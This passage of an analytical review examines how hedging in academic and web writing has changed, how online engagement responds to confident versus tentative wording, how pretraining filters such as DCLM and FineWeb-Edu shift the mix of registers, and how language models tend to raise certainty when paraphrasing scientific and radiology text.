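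The ratings need some caution because they are one model's readings of one publisher's articles. Thelwall did not compare them with human judgments, arguing that what matters here is how a model interprets the text. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot summarising an abstract, but less reasonable for pretraining, where a model learns from the words themselves, regardless of how another model would interpret them. GPT-OSS also saw the whole article at once, so it may have given discussions lower ratings partly because it associates discussions with caution. Rating each section separately, without its heading, would help to rule this out.

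Many articles were also excluded because they lacked one of the three sections. About 14,000 of the 34,000 sampled articles had all three ratings, but only 193 of the 1,217 from the humanities journal did, so the humanities result is the least certain.

Thelwall's finding is compatible with the one about news. News stories sound less certain than abstracts, but abstracts often sound more certain than the discussion sections of the same papers. News coverage might restore some of the caution that abstracts leave out, though none of these studies compared all three for the same papers.

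### How academic hedging has changed

A corpus with newer papers may contain less hedging. Yang and Guo compared articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020 and found that the rate of hedges fell by 36% to 40% in all four fields they studied. In education, it fell from 14,380 per million words to 8,810. Most of the decline came before 1990 in physics and mechanical engineering, and after 1990 in education and history.

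Boosters became rarer too, so the drop in hedges does not mean that writers replaced hedges with boosters. In education and history, boosters also fell by about a third, so the ratio of boosters to hedges hardly changed. But the share of text with neither grew, and readers tend to take bare claims as certain. A measure based only on the ratio would have missed this change. In mechanical engineering and physics, boosters fell by only about 7%, so they overtook hedges mainly because hedges became rarer.

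Larger counts, with less checking by hand, also show a decline in hedging. Yao and colleagues used a program to count hedges in 2,652 research articles that the journal *Science* published between 1997 and 2021, as Thelwall describes. The rate fell from 11,580 per million words to 6,742, according to the journal's news report, which the blog Behind the Black quotes in *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*. Hohmann and colleagues analysed nearly 21 million abstracts in medicine and health. Hedges made up almost one word in 100 in the 1950s and have since fallen by nearly half, as Bas reports in *Scientific writing in health and medicine is more direct and attention-grabbing*. Critics quoted there point out that the researchers did not separate papers by field or quality, so some of the fall may come from a change in the mix of papers.

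Hedging hasn't declined in every field. Yang and Guo mention an earlier study of articles from 1965 to 2015, which found that hedges became less common in applied linguistics and sociology but more common in biology and electrical engineering. Hedging has barely changed at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) counted words in the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. The typical paper had 9,800 hedges per million words in 1982 and 10,000 in 2026.

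Kosch and colleagues also compared CHI papers from 2021 to 2023 with those from 2024 to 2026, the first period after language models became widely available as writing tools. The rate of hedges barely changed. Boosters rose from 4,250 to 4,940 per million words, a 16% increase, and no earlier three-year period in the conference's history had a bigger shift. The difference between individual papers is still modest. If you picked one paper from each period at random, the later one would have the higher booster rate about three times in five.

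Language models may have caused some of this, but other things changed too. The conference more than doubled in size between 2020 and 2026, which brought in new authors, and its subject matter moved towards AI. Some other changes in style, such as longer words, seem to have begun around 2021 or 2022, before the models were widely available. The researchers also counted every word on their list regardless of context, and the list of boosters includes ordinary verbs like "show" and "demonstrate". If these verbs became more popular, the booster rate would rise even if authors were no more certain of their results.

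## Whether online engagement favours assertive writing

The first step in the argument linking web text to how confident assistants sound is the claim that assertive text gets a disproportionate share of online engagement. Whether it does depends on the type of engagement. Assertive posts seem to get slightly more likes, votes and shares, but tentative posts may get more replies, and readers may be a little more likely to keep reading tentative articles. The differences are mostly small once researchers account for author and topic.

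### Likes, votes and shares

Some of the evidence comes from advertising. For *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media*, Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren (2021) searched brands' Facebook and Twitter posts for words such as "always", "everything" and "forever". Posts with these words tended to get more likes, comments and shares. The sample had more than 15,000 posts, according to Pezzuti's article for marketers, *Expressing Certainty in Social Media Messages Engages Consumers*. One of the article's examples is a McDonald's post, "The complete package", which got 26,066 likes. But "complete" doesn't express how sure McDonald's is of a claim, and a company that size can expect thousands of likes for almost any post.

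Two experiments avoid the problem of comparing different brands. In one, people saw an advertisement warning that a computer crash could "ruin everything" and offering "the absolute best in data storage", or a milder version with "ruin things" and "the best". People who saw the stronger version were more inclined to like, comment on and share it. Neither version contains a hedge, though, so the experiment compares a firm claim with a firmer one and doesn't test whether hedging reduces engagement.

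Newspaper comments are closer to ordinary web writing. In *Expressions of Doubt in Online News Discussions*, Evans, Stavrova and colleagues (2021) studied 1.4 million *New York Times* comments, which other readers could recommend. They scored each comment for doubt using LIWC, a program that counts words from set lists, and combined the counts for tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") and certain ones ("always", "never"). A one-standard-deviation increase in doubt went with 4.8% to 7.0% fewer recommendations, depending on what else they controlled for. The average comment got 26 recommendations, so the difference is one or two recommendations.

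Tentative words lowered recommendations about four times as much as certain words raised them. Evans and colleagues take this to mean that readers punish doubt more than they reward confidence. Part of the gap may come from the word lists. When the researchers asked 400 people to write about issues they felt either doubtful or confident about, tentative words distinguished the two groups more than twice as well as certain words did. A list that measures confidence poorly would make the effect of confidence on recommendations look smaller than it is.

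The study controlled for newspaper section, length and several aspects of style, but not for when a comment was posted. Earlier comments may have had more time to collect votes. The doubt score also combined doubt about one's own claim with doubt about other people. For example, one high-doubt comment includes a complaint about not trusting Donald Trump.

Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, dealt better with differences between authors by comparing tweets from the same person. They collected tweets containing phrases such as "study shows" and "new paper", and scored 2.16 million of them with the certainty detector that Pei and Jurgens had trained on scientific findings. A tweet one standard deviation more uncertain than the user's average got about 4% fewer retweets. Without controls, the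 difference was only 2%, probably because uncertain tweets tended to be longer and longer tweets got more retweets.

The detector is less reliable on tweets than on the text it was trained on. Its scores correlated at 0.42 with readers' ratings of 100 tweets, which the researchers had picked from the most and least certain in a large sample. Choosing extreme cases usually raises a correlation, so the detector probably does worse on ordinary tweets. Topic could also matter, even among tweets by a single author, because the author may word a striking result more firmly and readers may retweet it more.

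Stavrova and colleagues ran an experiment that held the topic fixed. They took ten of the tweets and had ChatGPT write an assertive and a hedged version of each. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic helps the body absorb amino acids or "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. Each of 292 people read five assertive and five hedged tweets and rated how willing they would be to share them. They were about a fifth of a standard deviation less willing to share the hedged tweets and trusted them about two-fifths of a standard deviation less.

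This is good evidence that wording alone can affect people's willingness to share, but the hedged tweets were unusually hedged. The detector gave them an average uncertainty of 5.19, near the top of the range for real tweets. The firm versions averaged 3.32, close to the real-tweet average of 3.33, despite boosters like "unequivocally". So the experiment mostly shows that heavy hedging makes people less willing to share. It didn't include a plain version, so it doesn't show whether boosters help at all.

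### Replies

Soufan (2026), in *Linguistic Uncertainty and Reply Engagement on X*, found that uncertain posts got more engagement on average than certain ones, especially in replies. The sample was 2,258 English posts on three topics from three days in April 2026. A post counted as uncertain if it contained at least one uncertainty marker from a list.

| Topic | Posts | Uncertain | Replies | Reposts | Likes |
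|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 629 | 44.2% | +122% | +30% | +96% |
| Inflation | 934 | 29.3% | +22% | +62% | +20% |
| US politics | 695 | 29.5% | +132% | +20% | +10% |
| All posts | 2,258 | 33.5% | +82% | +13% | +3% |

Soufan describes the gap as largest for replies in all three topics, but for inflation it was largest for reposts. The bottom row is also misleading. Uncertain posts got 9.7% to 96% more likes within individual topics but only 3% more overall, because they were most common in the Federal Reserve topic, where posts of either kind get few likes. If uncertain and certain posts had the same mix of topics, the gaps would be about 108% for replies, 25% for reposts and 17% for likes. The uneven mix of topics therefore hides part of the difference and does not account for it.

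A few very popular posts have a large effect on these averages. Soufan also ran a regression on the logarithm of replies plus one, which reduces the influence of such posts, and controlled for topic, length and links. In this regression, replies plus one were about 13% higher for uncertain posts. The result for total engagement was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.094). Neither model controlled for follower count, which was by far the strongest predictor of retweets in Stavrova and colleagues' data.

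The word list is a bigger problem. It includes "might" and "I think", but also question marks and rumour words such as "allegedly". Someone who posts "Will the Fed cut rates?" is asking for replies, so the replies don't show how people respond to hedged claims. Questions can also affect readers' attitudes, as in the Engaging News Project's *Clickbait Headlines*, where headlines written as questions led to more negative attitudes than traditional ones. Soufan did not check the English list against human judgments.

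An earlier study, *Linguistic Uncertainty and Engagement in Arabic-Language X (formerly Twitter) Discourse* (Soufan, 2026), used a similar list in Arabic to flag uncertain posts among 16,695 about Lebanon, collected over 35 days. The flagged posts got 82% more replies, 65% more reposts and 47% more likes. A native speaker did check this list, using 200 of the posts, and only 47% of those it had flagged expressed uncertainty.

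Soufan argues that such errors would make the true difference look smaller. That would be right if the errors were random, but many of the false alarms were news updates, and news from a country in crisis may attract attention regardless of wording. In addition, about 41% of the Arabic posts were replies, which may reach fewer people. The English study is the better test in this respect because it left replies out.

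Pezzuti and colleagues found more comments on brand posts that used words expressing certainty, so even the findings on replies are inconsistent. People may reply to a company's slogan for different reasons than they reply to a stranger's question. Soufan's finding on reposts also conflicts with Stavrova and colleagues' finding on retweets. Stavrova and colleagues' finding deserves more weight as evidence about hedging, because their sample was almost a thousand times larger than Soufan's English one and they compared tweets by the same user.

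### Clicks and reading time

People usually read at least part of a text before they like it or reply to it. In *Linguistic Drivers of Content Consumption*, Berger, Moe and Schweidel (2023) studied how far people read, using records of how far down the page readers scrolled in 649,129 visits to 35,448 articles on nine websites. For each paragraph, they estimated how its wording affected the chance that the reader would continue to the next one, controlling for topic, publisher, device and position in the article.

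Readers were slightly more likely to continue after paragraphs with more tentative words (a coefficient of 0.006, p < 0.001). Words expressing certainty had a coefficient of −0.001, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) and is only very weak evidence that such words go with less reading. Both effects look small compared with that of anxious language, which had a coefficient of 0.042.

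Berger and colleagues also ran experiments, but these varied emotion, not hedging. In one, 80% of participants chose to continue reading a story about a falling stock market when it described investors as anxious, compared with 71% when it described them as angry and 52% when it described them as sad. Anxious wording left participants feeling less sure than angry wording did, which fits the idea that people read on to resolve uncertainty. But a writer can make readers uncertain about what will happen without hedging. "Investors are worried", for example, is an unhedged claim.

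Clicks would be easier to study experimentally, because publishers already test headlines on their readers. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) used an archive of 32,487 such tests by the news site Upworthy. Upworthy randomly showed each visitor one of several headlines for the same article, so author, topic and timing could not explain a difference in clicks. In one pair, 12.3% of visitors shown one headline clicked on it, compared with 5.5% for the other.

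The researchers tested hypotheses about emotion, length, readability, articles and pronouns, but not certainty. Counting hedges and boosters in the same headlines could give a more reliable answer than the observational studies above, but headlines are short and may contain too few hedges.

### Why people might respond differently to confidence and doubt

Researchers often explain the advantage of assertive posts by the confidence heuristic, people's tendency to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence. This is reasonable when they know nothing else about the speaker, since people who know more are often surer. But according to Evans and colleagues, once people can see how often advisers were right, they prefer the ones whose confidence matched their accuracy. Readers of a comment thread rarely find out whether a stranger was right, so confidence may influence them more than it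 influences people who know each other.

Doubt can also make a writer seem more honest. In earlier research that Evans and colleagues cite, readers found positive restaurant reviews more authentic when they included some doubt, because someone paid to write a fake review would be unlikely to express reservations. This might help hedged reviews on shopping sites, where readers worry about fakes, even if hedged comments get fewer votes on a newspaper's site.

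Some hedges also sound more confident than others. In *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, Oba and Berger wrote 26 hedged versions of "This will be a great grill". They had 15 people rate how good the grill seemed and how likely they would be to buy it, and another 21 rate how confident the speaker sounded. Hedges that suggested a higher probability were more persuasive. So were hedges with "I", "me" or "my", apparently because they made the speaker sound surer of the claim. The samples were small, but if the result holds, "I think" may weaken a post less than "possibly" does, and a word list that counts the two alike will miss the difference.

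Pezzuti and colleagues give a related explanation based on power. In their experiments, brands that used words expressing certainty seemed more powerful, and this made people more willing to engage with them. The effect was stronger among people who accept unequal power in society.

Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, found that boosters such as "certain" can make a speaker seem less confident. In one of their nine studies, a man in a pub says that a town is 50 miles away, and another says he is *certain* that a different town is 50 miles away. When asked which man seemed more confident, 58% of participants chose the first. People seldom say they are certain of something unless somebody might disagree, so the word can suggest that the claim is open to dispute.

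This could also explain why tentative words mattered so much more than certain ones in the *New York Times* comments. Readers may prefer bare assertions to hedged ones but care little about boosters. If so, engagement would favour text with fewer markers of any kind, and a researcher who looked only for more boosters would miss the change.

Soufan suggests that expressing uncertainty draws extra replies because a question or a hedge leaves something for other people to add, correct or guess at, whereas a firm statement can seem to close the subject. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Soufan did not examine what the replies said. It is also compatible with the confidence heuristic, since people may hesitate to share a claim that its author seems to doubt but be happy to reply to it.

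### How a small preference adds up

Suppose half of all posts are assertive and half are hedged, and each assertive post gets 1.2 times the weight of a hedged one. (These numbers are invented.) The assertive share of the weighted text is then

0.5 × 1.2 / (0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 54.5%.

If the same preference acts again on the resulting text, the assertive share rises to about 59%. Each round multiplies the ratio of assertive to hedged text by 1.2, so after ten rounds the assertive share would be about 86%. A weak preference could therefore have a large effect, but only if it acts repeatedly, for example because writers keep copying whatever was popular in the previous round.

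The measured preferences are probably weaker than this. Stavrova and colleagues' estimate implies that a tweet two standard deviations more uncertain than another by the same user will get about 8% fewer retweets. This corresponds to a weight of about 1.09, which would raise the assertive share from 50% to 52% in one round.

The effect of weighting posts by engagement also depends on the kind of engagement used. In Soufan's English sample, uncertain posts made up 33.5% of the total and received about 34% of likes and 36% of reposts, but 48% of replies. Weighting these posts by likes would barely change the share of uncertain writing, while weighting them by replies would raise it substantially.

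### Why the preference may not reach a corpus

All of these shares give a page more weight if more people see it or respond to it. A web crawl usually comes closer to counting each page equally, because it stores a page once however many people liked it. In the invented example, assertive writing would make up 54.5% of what people see but still 50% of the pages in the crawl. Popular text gets copied to other sites, but developers who deduplicate their data remove many of the copies.

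To study recommendations, Berger and colleagues gave 10,000 simulated users an average preference for anxious content and let an algorithm recommend more of whatever each user had engaged with. After ten rounds, the anxious share of recommendations had risen from about 50% to 63%. Nobody in the simulation had written anything new, so a crawler would have found the same pages as before.

Engagement could still change the pages if writers learn from it. Gligorić and colleagues describe how Upworthy and similar publishers used headline tests to develop the style now called clickbait. Pezzuti's article advises managers to write with more certainty if they want more likes. These are examples of publishers and marketers responding to engagement, but they don't measure a change in hedging. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same writers over time and see whether they hedged less after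 their more assertive posts did well, which none of the engagement studies here did.

Engagement may also affect what stays online. People might delete posts that nobody liked, and a publisher might keep its popular articles when it closes an old section of its site. If hedged posts got less engagement, fewer of them would remain for a crawler to find. The engagement studies measured responses to posts but not which posts later disappeared, so the size of this effect is unknown.

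Replies could have the opposite effect, because a crawler that saves a forum thread saves the replies along with the original post. A hedged question with forty replies therefore adds far more text to the corpus than a firm statement with none. Whether the replies make the corpus more or less hedged depends on their wording. Evans and colleagues found that replies to doubtful comments were less emotional, but did not measure whether they were more tentative.

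Finally, dataset builders can choose pages by engagement, as some have done by collecting links that Reddit users upvoted. This would carry readers' preferences into a corpus even if no writer changed style and no page disappeared. The effect on hedging depends on which votes or links the builders use and how strictly they filter by them, and studies of likes and shares cannot measure this effect.

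## How pretraining filters and machine rewriting change the mix

Developers train on only a small part of the text that crawlers collect. Li, Fang and colleagues (*DataComp-LM*, 2024) filtered 240 trillion tokens of web text down to a training set of 3.8 trillion, less than 2%. When so much is removed, a filter that rejects hedged pages even slightly more often than others could noticeably change the text that remains. None of the common filters is designed to detect hedges, but several respond to features that vary with tone, such as a page's length, register, or resemblance to a set of example documents.

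### From crawl to corpus

People might compare their experiences with a sleep supplement in a forum thread, while a shop sells the same supplement on a product page. Both pages have to get through several steps before a model trains on them.

A program first extracts the text from each page's code. It is designed to keep the main content and drop menus and footers, so it might also drop "results may vary" from the bottom of the shop's page. Li and colleagues found that stricter extraction led to models with higher benchmark scores, but they did not compare wording.

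A language filter and a set of simple rules come next. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites and used each site's "about" page to work out its topic. One common set of rules checks a page's length, repetition, symbols, and use of everyday words such as "the" and "with". These rules removed 40% of pages from a group of online stores, but only 19% of pages from groups of legal sites and blogs. Language filters also tended to give shops low scores, because their pages often list product names instead of using full sentences. The supplement's product page is therefore more likely to be removed than the forum thread, for reasons unrelated to how firmly either is worded.

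After deduplication, many developers use a quality classifier to score the remaining pages and keep those that score highest. Li and colleagues kept only the top 10%.

Some developers also reweight the corpus, often to improve benchmark scores. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained 512 small models on different mixtures of page formats and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two benchmarks. The predicted mixture for MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, raised academic writing from 2.7% of the text to 16.8%. The one for HellaSwag, which tests common sense, lowered academic writing to 1.9% and raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.2%. Research articles contain many hedges, while tutorials consist largely of instructions, so a developer's choice of benchmark could unintentionally change the amount of hedging in the corpus.

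### Where readers' votes enter

WebText, the corpus OpenAI built for GPT-2, made the most direct use of votes. According to OpenAI's 2019 report on that model, the company collected only pages whose Reddit links had received at least three karma, Reddit's measure of upvotes minus downvotes. This is a weak filter for tone because a threshold of three mainly separates links that nobody noticed from links that a few people liked, and some of those people may have read only the headline before voting.

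Developers then began to train classifiers on such pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish trusted text, including WebText, from ordinary web pages. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) reports that it discarded about 98.7% of the crawl. EleutherAI used a similar classifier for the Pile, based on Reddit-linked pages. With this method, a page can enter the corpus without any votes if its wording resembles that of pages that received them.

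Li and colleagues chose different examples to train the classifier that filtered their corpus, DCLM. They combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses, with high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In the main comparison, models trained on the text this classifier selected averaged 41.0 on 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 when the classifier's examples came from Wikipedia and 34.7 when they came from pages linked on Reddit.

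Votes helped choose the Reddit posts, but they probably had little effect on which tone the classifier learned to score highly. Its negative examples were random web pages, not explanations that Reddit users had voted down. The classifier therefore learned how popular explanations differ from typical web pages, mostly because they are explanations. Even if voters slightly preferred assertive answers, the chosen posts could still be more hedged than the average web page. On Stack Exchange, for instance, Zhou and colleagues found more hedges in answers than in questions.

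The other half of the examples may matter more. Wettig and colleagues describe the DCLM examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4, which had already gone through post-training. If GPT-4's responses had a typical level of certainty, the classifier could favour web pages that share it. GPT-4's style could then influence the pretraining of later models even if none of its text entered their corpus.

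Li and colleagues also tested a filter based directly on popularity. It kept the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a score that depends on how many pages link to a page and how prominent those linking pages are. A model trained on the filtered pages scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 for a model trained without the filter. Developers who choose filters by benchmark results therefore have little reason to use this one.

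Example-based classifiers are still in use. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, call the DCLM classifier widely used. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) applies the same general method to many languages. It uses 100,000 positive examples per language, some of which seem to be prompts joined to their responses.

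The corpus in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. Its developers reweight web pages by quality within each topic instead of applying one cutoff to everything. They then train on another 100 billion tokens that combine their best text with question answering, instructions and other task data. These projects are all open, but many leading companies reveal little about how they filter their data, so votes could affect their corpora more or less than they affect these.

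### How a quality classifier scores a page

The DCLM classifier uses fastText, a program for sorting large amounts of text quickly. It breaks a page into single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and ignores any longer structure. In training, each word or pair gets a weight, which is high if it is typical of the example documents and low if it is typical of ordinary web pages. The page's score depends on the average of its *N* weights:

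log-odds that the page belongs with the examples = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *N*.

Because this is an average, a few hedges can't change it much. Suppose a page has 500 words, which makes 999 features: 500 single words and 499 pairs. Suppose also that it contains five hedges, which would be a high rate even for a research article that hedges by today's standards in physics. Each hedge affects one word and two pairs, so together they affect 15 features, or 1.5% of the total. If the weights of these features were 2 points lower than they would be without the hedges, the log-odds would fall by 0.03 and the odds by about 3%. (These weights are invented, and the real ones could be larger.)

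A register's overall style affects far more features. Forum posts contain "I", "you", contractions and questions, while product pages contain phrases such as "free shipping". A classifier that gives forum posts high scores would bring their hedges into the corpus even if the hedges had no effect on the score. An easy way to test for such an effect would be to delete the hedges from a sample of pages, rescore the pages with the public DCLM classifier, and count how many cross the cutoff.

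One might expect filtered text to become more like the examples as the filter becomes stricter. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why this doesn't always happen. An ideal classifier would give a page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*ₑ(*x*) / (*p*ₑ(*x*) + *p*ᵥ(*x*)),

where *p*ₑ is how likely the page is among the examples and *p*ᵥ is how likely it is on the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose that a chatty explanatory style makes up 10% of the examples and 1% of the web, while an encyclopedic style makes up 30% of both. The ratios are 10 and 1, so a strict filter would mostly keep chatty pages, although the encyclopedic style is three times as common in the examples.

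Nait Saada and colleagues saw this effect when they trained models on the top-scoring pages from a large web corpus. As they kept a smaller share of pages, scores on a science benchmark generally rose, but beyond a certain point the models became worse at predicting the example documents. This happened with every set of examples, including a combination of OpenHermes and r/ExplainLikeImFive, except one drawn from the benchmark itself. Their classifier was not fastText, but the argument about ratios applies to both. So researchers can't predict how much hedging a filtered corpus will contain from the number of hedges in the examples alone.

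### What audits of filters have found

Audits compare text before and after filtering, or the pages a filter would keep with those it would drop. They have found large changes in the mix of text.

Gao tested a fastText classifier that gave high scores to pages resembling those linked from Reddit, at strictness levels that discarded 41% to 93% of documents. The share of text that resembled books stayed about the same until the filter discarded around 60% of documents, then fell sharply. Text that resembled medical abstracts began to disappear even sooner. Medical abstracts are fairly hedged, so losing them could lower a corpus's hedging rate.

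Lucy and colleagues found that the topics a classifier scored higher depended on the text it used as an example. If developers kept only the 10% of pages that most resembled Reddit-linked text, they would keep 32% of the pages from news and media sites. A classifier that used Wikipedia as its example scored pages about research, film and music higher.

Longer pages also scored higher on nearly every classifier, even after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic, region and whether the site belonged to an individual or an organisation. The only exception was a filter that measured how well a simple model of Wikipedia text could predict the page. Filters that favour longer pages would tend to remove short product descriptions. Their effect on forums is harder to guess, because a short reply such as "maybe try magnesium" can stay in the data as part of a long thread.

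Wettig and colleagues measured changes in format more directly. They sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, using a classifier trained to imitate labels from a large Llama model. They then selected about 30 billion tokens with each of two popular filters. One was the DCLM classifier. The other, FineWeb-Edu, imitates a Llama model's ratings of how educational a page is. These are some of the resulting shares, as percentages of tokens:

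| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Comments and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM classifier both remove most product pages, but FineWeb-Edu roughly halves the share of comments and forums, while the DCLM classifier raises it by half. FineWeb-Edu also greatly increases the share of both academic writing, which hedges a lot, and knowledge articles, which probably hedge much less. The net effect on hedging isn't obvious for either filter.

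Other definitions of quality give different results. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on human or other reference labels of quality and applied it to more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl. The classifier was most likely to give high ratings to explanatory and news articles about science and health, and it gave most pages from online communities low ratings. Filtering by these ratings would probably remove much of the forum text that the DCLM classifier keeps.

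Filters can also change which pages survive within a format. To measure this effect, Wettig and colleagues trained models on the same mix of topics and formats that each filter produced, but with pages picked at random within each combination. The mix alone accounted for 84% of the average benchmark gain from the FineWeb-Edu filter. It accounted for only 35% of the gain from the DCLM classifier, so most of that gain probably came from which pages the classifier chose within each combination. Those pages could also differ from the rest in tone.

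None of these audits counted hedges or boosters before and after filtering, and no published audit may have done so. The table therefore shows that filters change how much text from hedged and assertive registers remains, but not whether they make the corpus as a whole more assertive.

An audit of dialect shows one way to fill this gap. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined how much African American Language remains in pretraining corpora. One comparison used two versions of C4, a web corpus, that differ only in whether its builders removed pages containing words from a block list. The list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had labeled as African American Language. Deas and colleagues also counted 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all of them were rarer in the filtered version. Researchers could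 run the same comparison for hedges and boosters.

The automatic labels needed checking by hand here too. Native speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to contain it, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names.

### Separating a change of mix from a change within registers

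A filter can change a corpus's hedging rate in two ways. It can change how much of each register the corpus contains, or it can keep the more hedged or less hedged pages within a register. To separate these effects, an investigator measures each register's share and hedging rate before and after filtering. The total change then divides exactly into two parts:

total change = sum of (change in share × average rate) + sum of (average share × change in rate).

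Each sum runs over all registers, and each average is the midpoint between the values before and after filtering. The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changes within registers.

Here is an invented example in which the filter changes only the mix:

| Register | Hedges per million words | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 3,000 | 20% | 10% |
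| Informational pages | 1,500 | 50% | 80% |
| Promotional pages | 800 | 30% | 10% |

Before filtering, the average is 0.2 × 3,000 + 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.3 × 800 = 1,590 hedges per million words. After filtering, it is 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.8 × 1,500 + 0.1 × 800 = 1,580. The filter halves the share of forums and cuts the share of promotional pages by two-thirds. The average barely changes because the corpus loses 300 hedges per million words from forums and 160 from promotional pages, but gains 450 from informational pages.

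Filtering could still affect a model's answers to casual questions more than the average suggests. Forums supplied 38% of the hedges before filtering but 19% afterwards, so the filtered text has fewer examples of how people hedge in conversation.

These changes in share are close to those FineWeb-Edu made to discussion and product pages. If the filter instead changed the two shares in the same proportions as the DCLM classifier did, forums would rise to about 30% and promotional pages would fall to about 7%. With the same invented hedging rates, the average would rise 19%, to about 1,900. Two filters that both remove advertising could therefore have very different effects on hedging.

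Now suppose that the first filter also preferred firmly worded informational pages, so that their hedging rate fell from 1,500 to 1,300. The new average would be 1,420, a drop of 170 from the original. The change in mix would account for 40 of this:

−0.1 × 3,000 + 0.3 × 1,400 − 0.2 × 800 = −40.

The change within informational pages would account for the other 130, which is their average share of 65% multiplied by the drop of 200.

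The result depends on how finely the investigator divides the registers. If informational pages include both textbooks and research articles, a filter that replaced articles with textbooks would seem to lower hedging within the register, even though it only changed the mix of textbooks and articles. The investigator should therefore repeat the calculation with narrower categories. Comparing pages of similar length within each register would also help, since a filter that keeps more long pages could change the hedging rate without selecting for tone.

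The same calculation works for boosters and for the share of claims that are bare assertions.

### When a model rewrites the text

Some developers now have a language model reword web pages before training on them, as NVIDIA did for part of its Nemotron-CC corpus. The aim may be to turn a messy page into clear prose, or to get more training text from a good one. If the model drops words like "may" when it rewords a page, the corpus becomes more assertive even if no pages are filtered out.

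The best evidence that this could happen comes from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models preserve a text's level of certainty when people ask them to rephrase or simplify it. In one case, a radiology report listed lung disease among the possible explanations for an X-ray finding, and the model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

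Belem and colleagues needed a way to detect small changes in certainty. Earlier detectors scored each text separately, but the scores were often so close to the maximum that they couldn't distinguish fairly certain texts from very certain ones. The researchers instead showed GPT-5.4-mini the original and the rewrite together, labeled only "Text A" and "Text B". The model rated which one expressed the main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. The researchers ran each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a tie if the model picked a different text each time.

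To check this judge, they recruited 138 people to make the same comparisons for 240 pairs of texts and excluded 9 who failed quality checks, leaving 129. Agreement between annotators was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the annotators' average, while a typical annotator's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others.

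The judge thus predicts the average reader's judgment at least as well as one person would, but a correlation of 0.47 still allows many errors. Random errors would make the overall rate of change look too high, because the judge would sometimes mark a difference where most readers see none. They would be less likely to explain why changes go more often in one direction, since random errors should go in both.

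The main tests used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Five models paraphrased the findings and rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. They also paraphrased the radiology sentences and simplified them for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which the level of certainty changed:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
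|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The highest rates came from news rewriting, where Claude and Gemini often used phrases such as "researchers have discovered". Journalistic style doesn't fully explain this, because the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of pairs when it compared the findings with news versions written by people.

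Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In science, however, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often. In radiology, Llama made more decreases than increases, while GPT-5.4 nano made three times as many increases as decreases.

Part of this pattern could arise because a very tentative sentence has more room to become more certain than less certain, but the imbalance remained when Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of tentative and firm originals. In science, four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the tentative findings more certain, but only 20% to 50% of the firm ones less certain.

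They also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. In science, most of the change happened in the first round. In radiology, certainty kept growing with each round. Claude Haiku had raised it in 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five, while decreases in certainty stayed roughly constant for all the models. Radiology sentences contained about three times as many epistemic markers per word, so the models had more hedges to remove. This may explain the continued growth, but the researchers did not establish that it was the cause.

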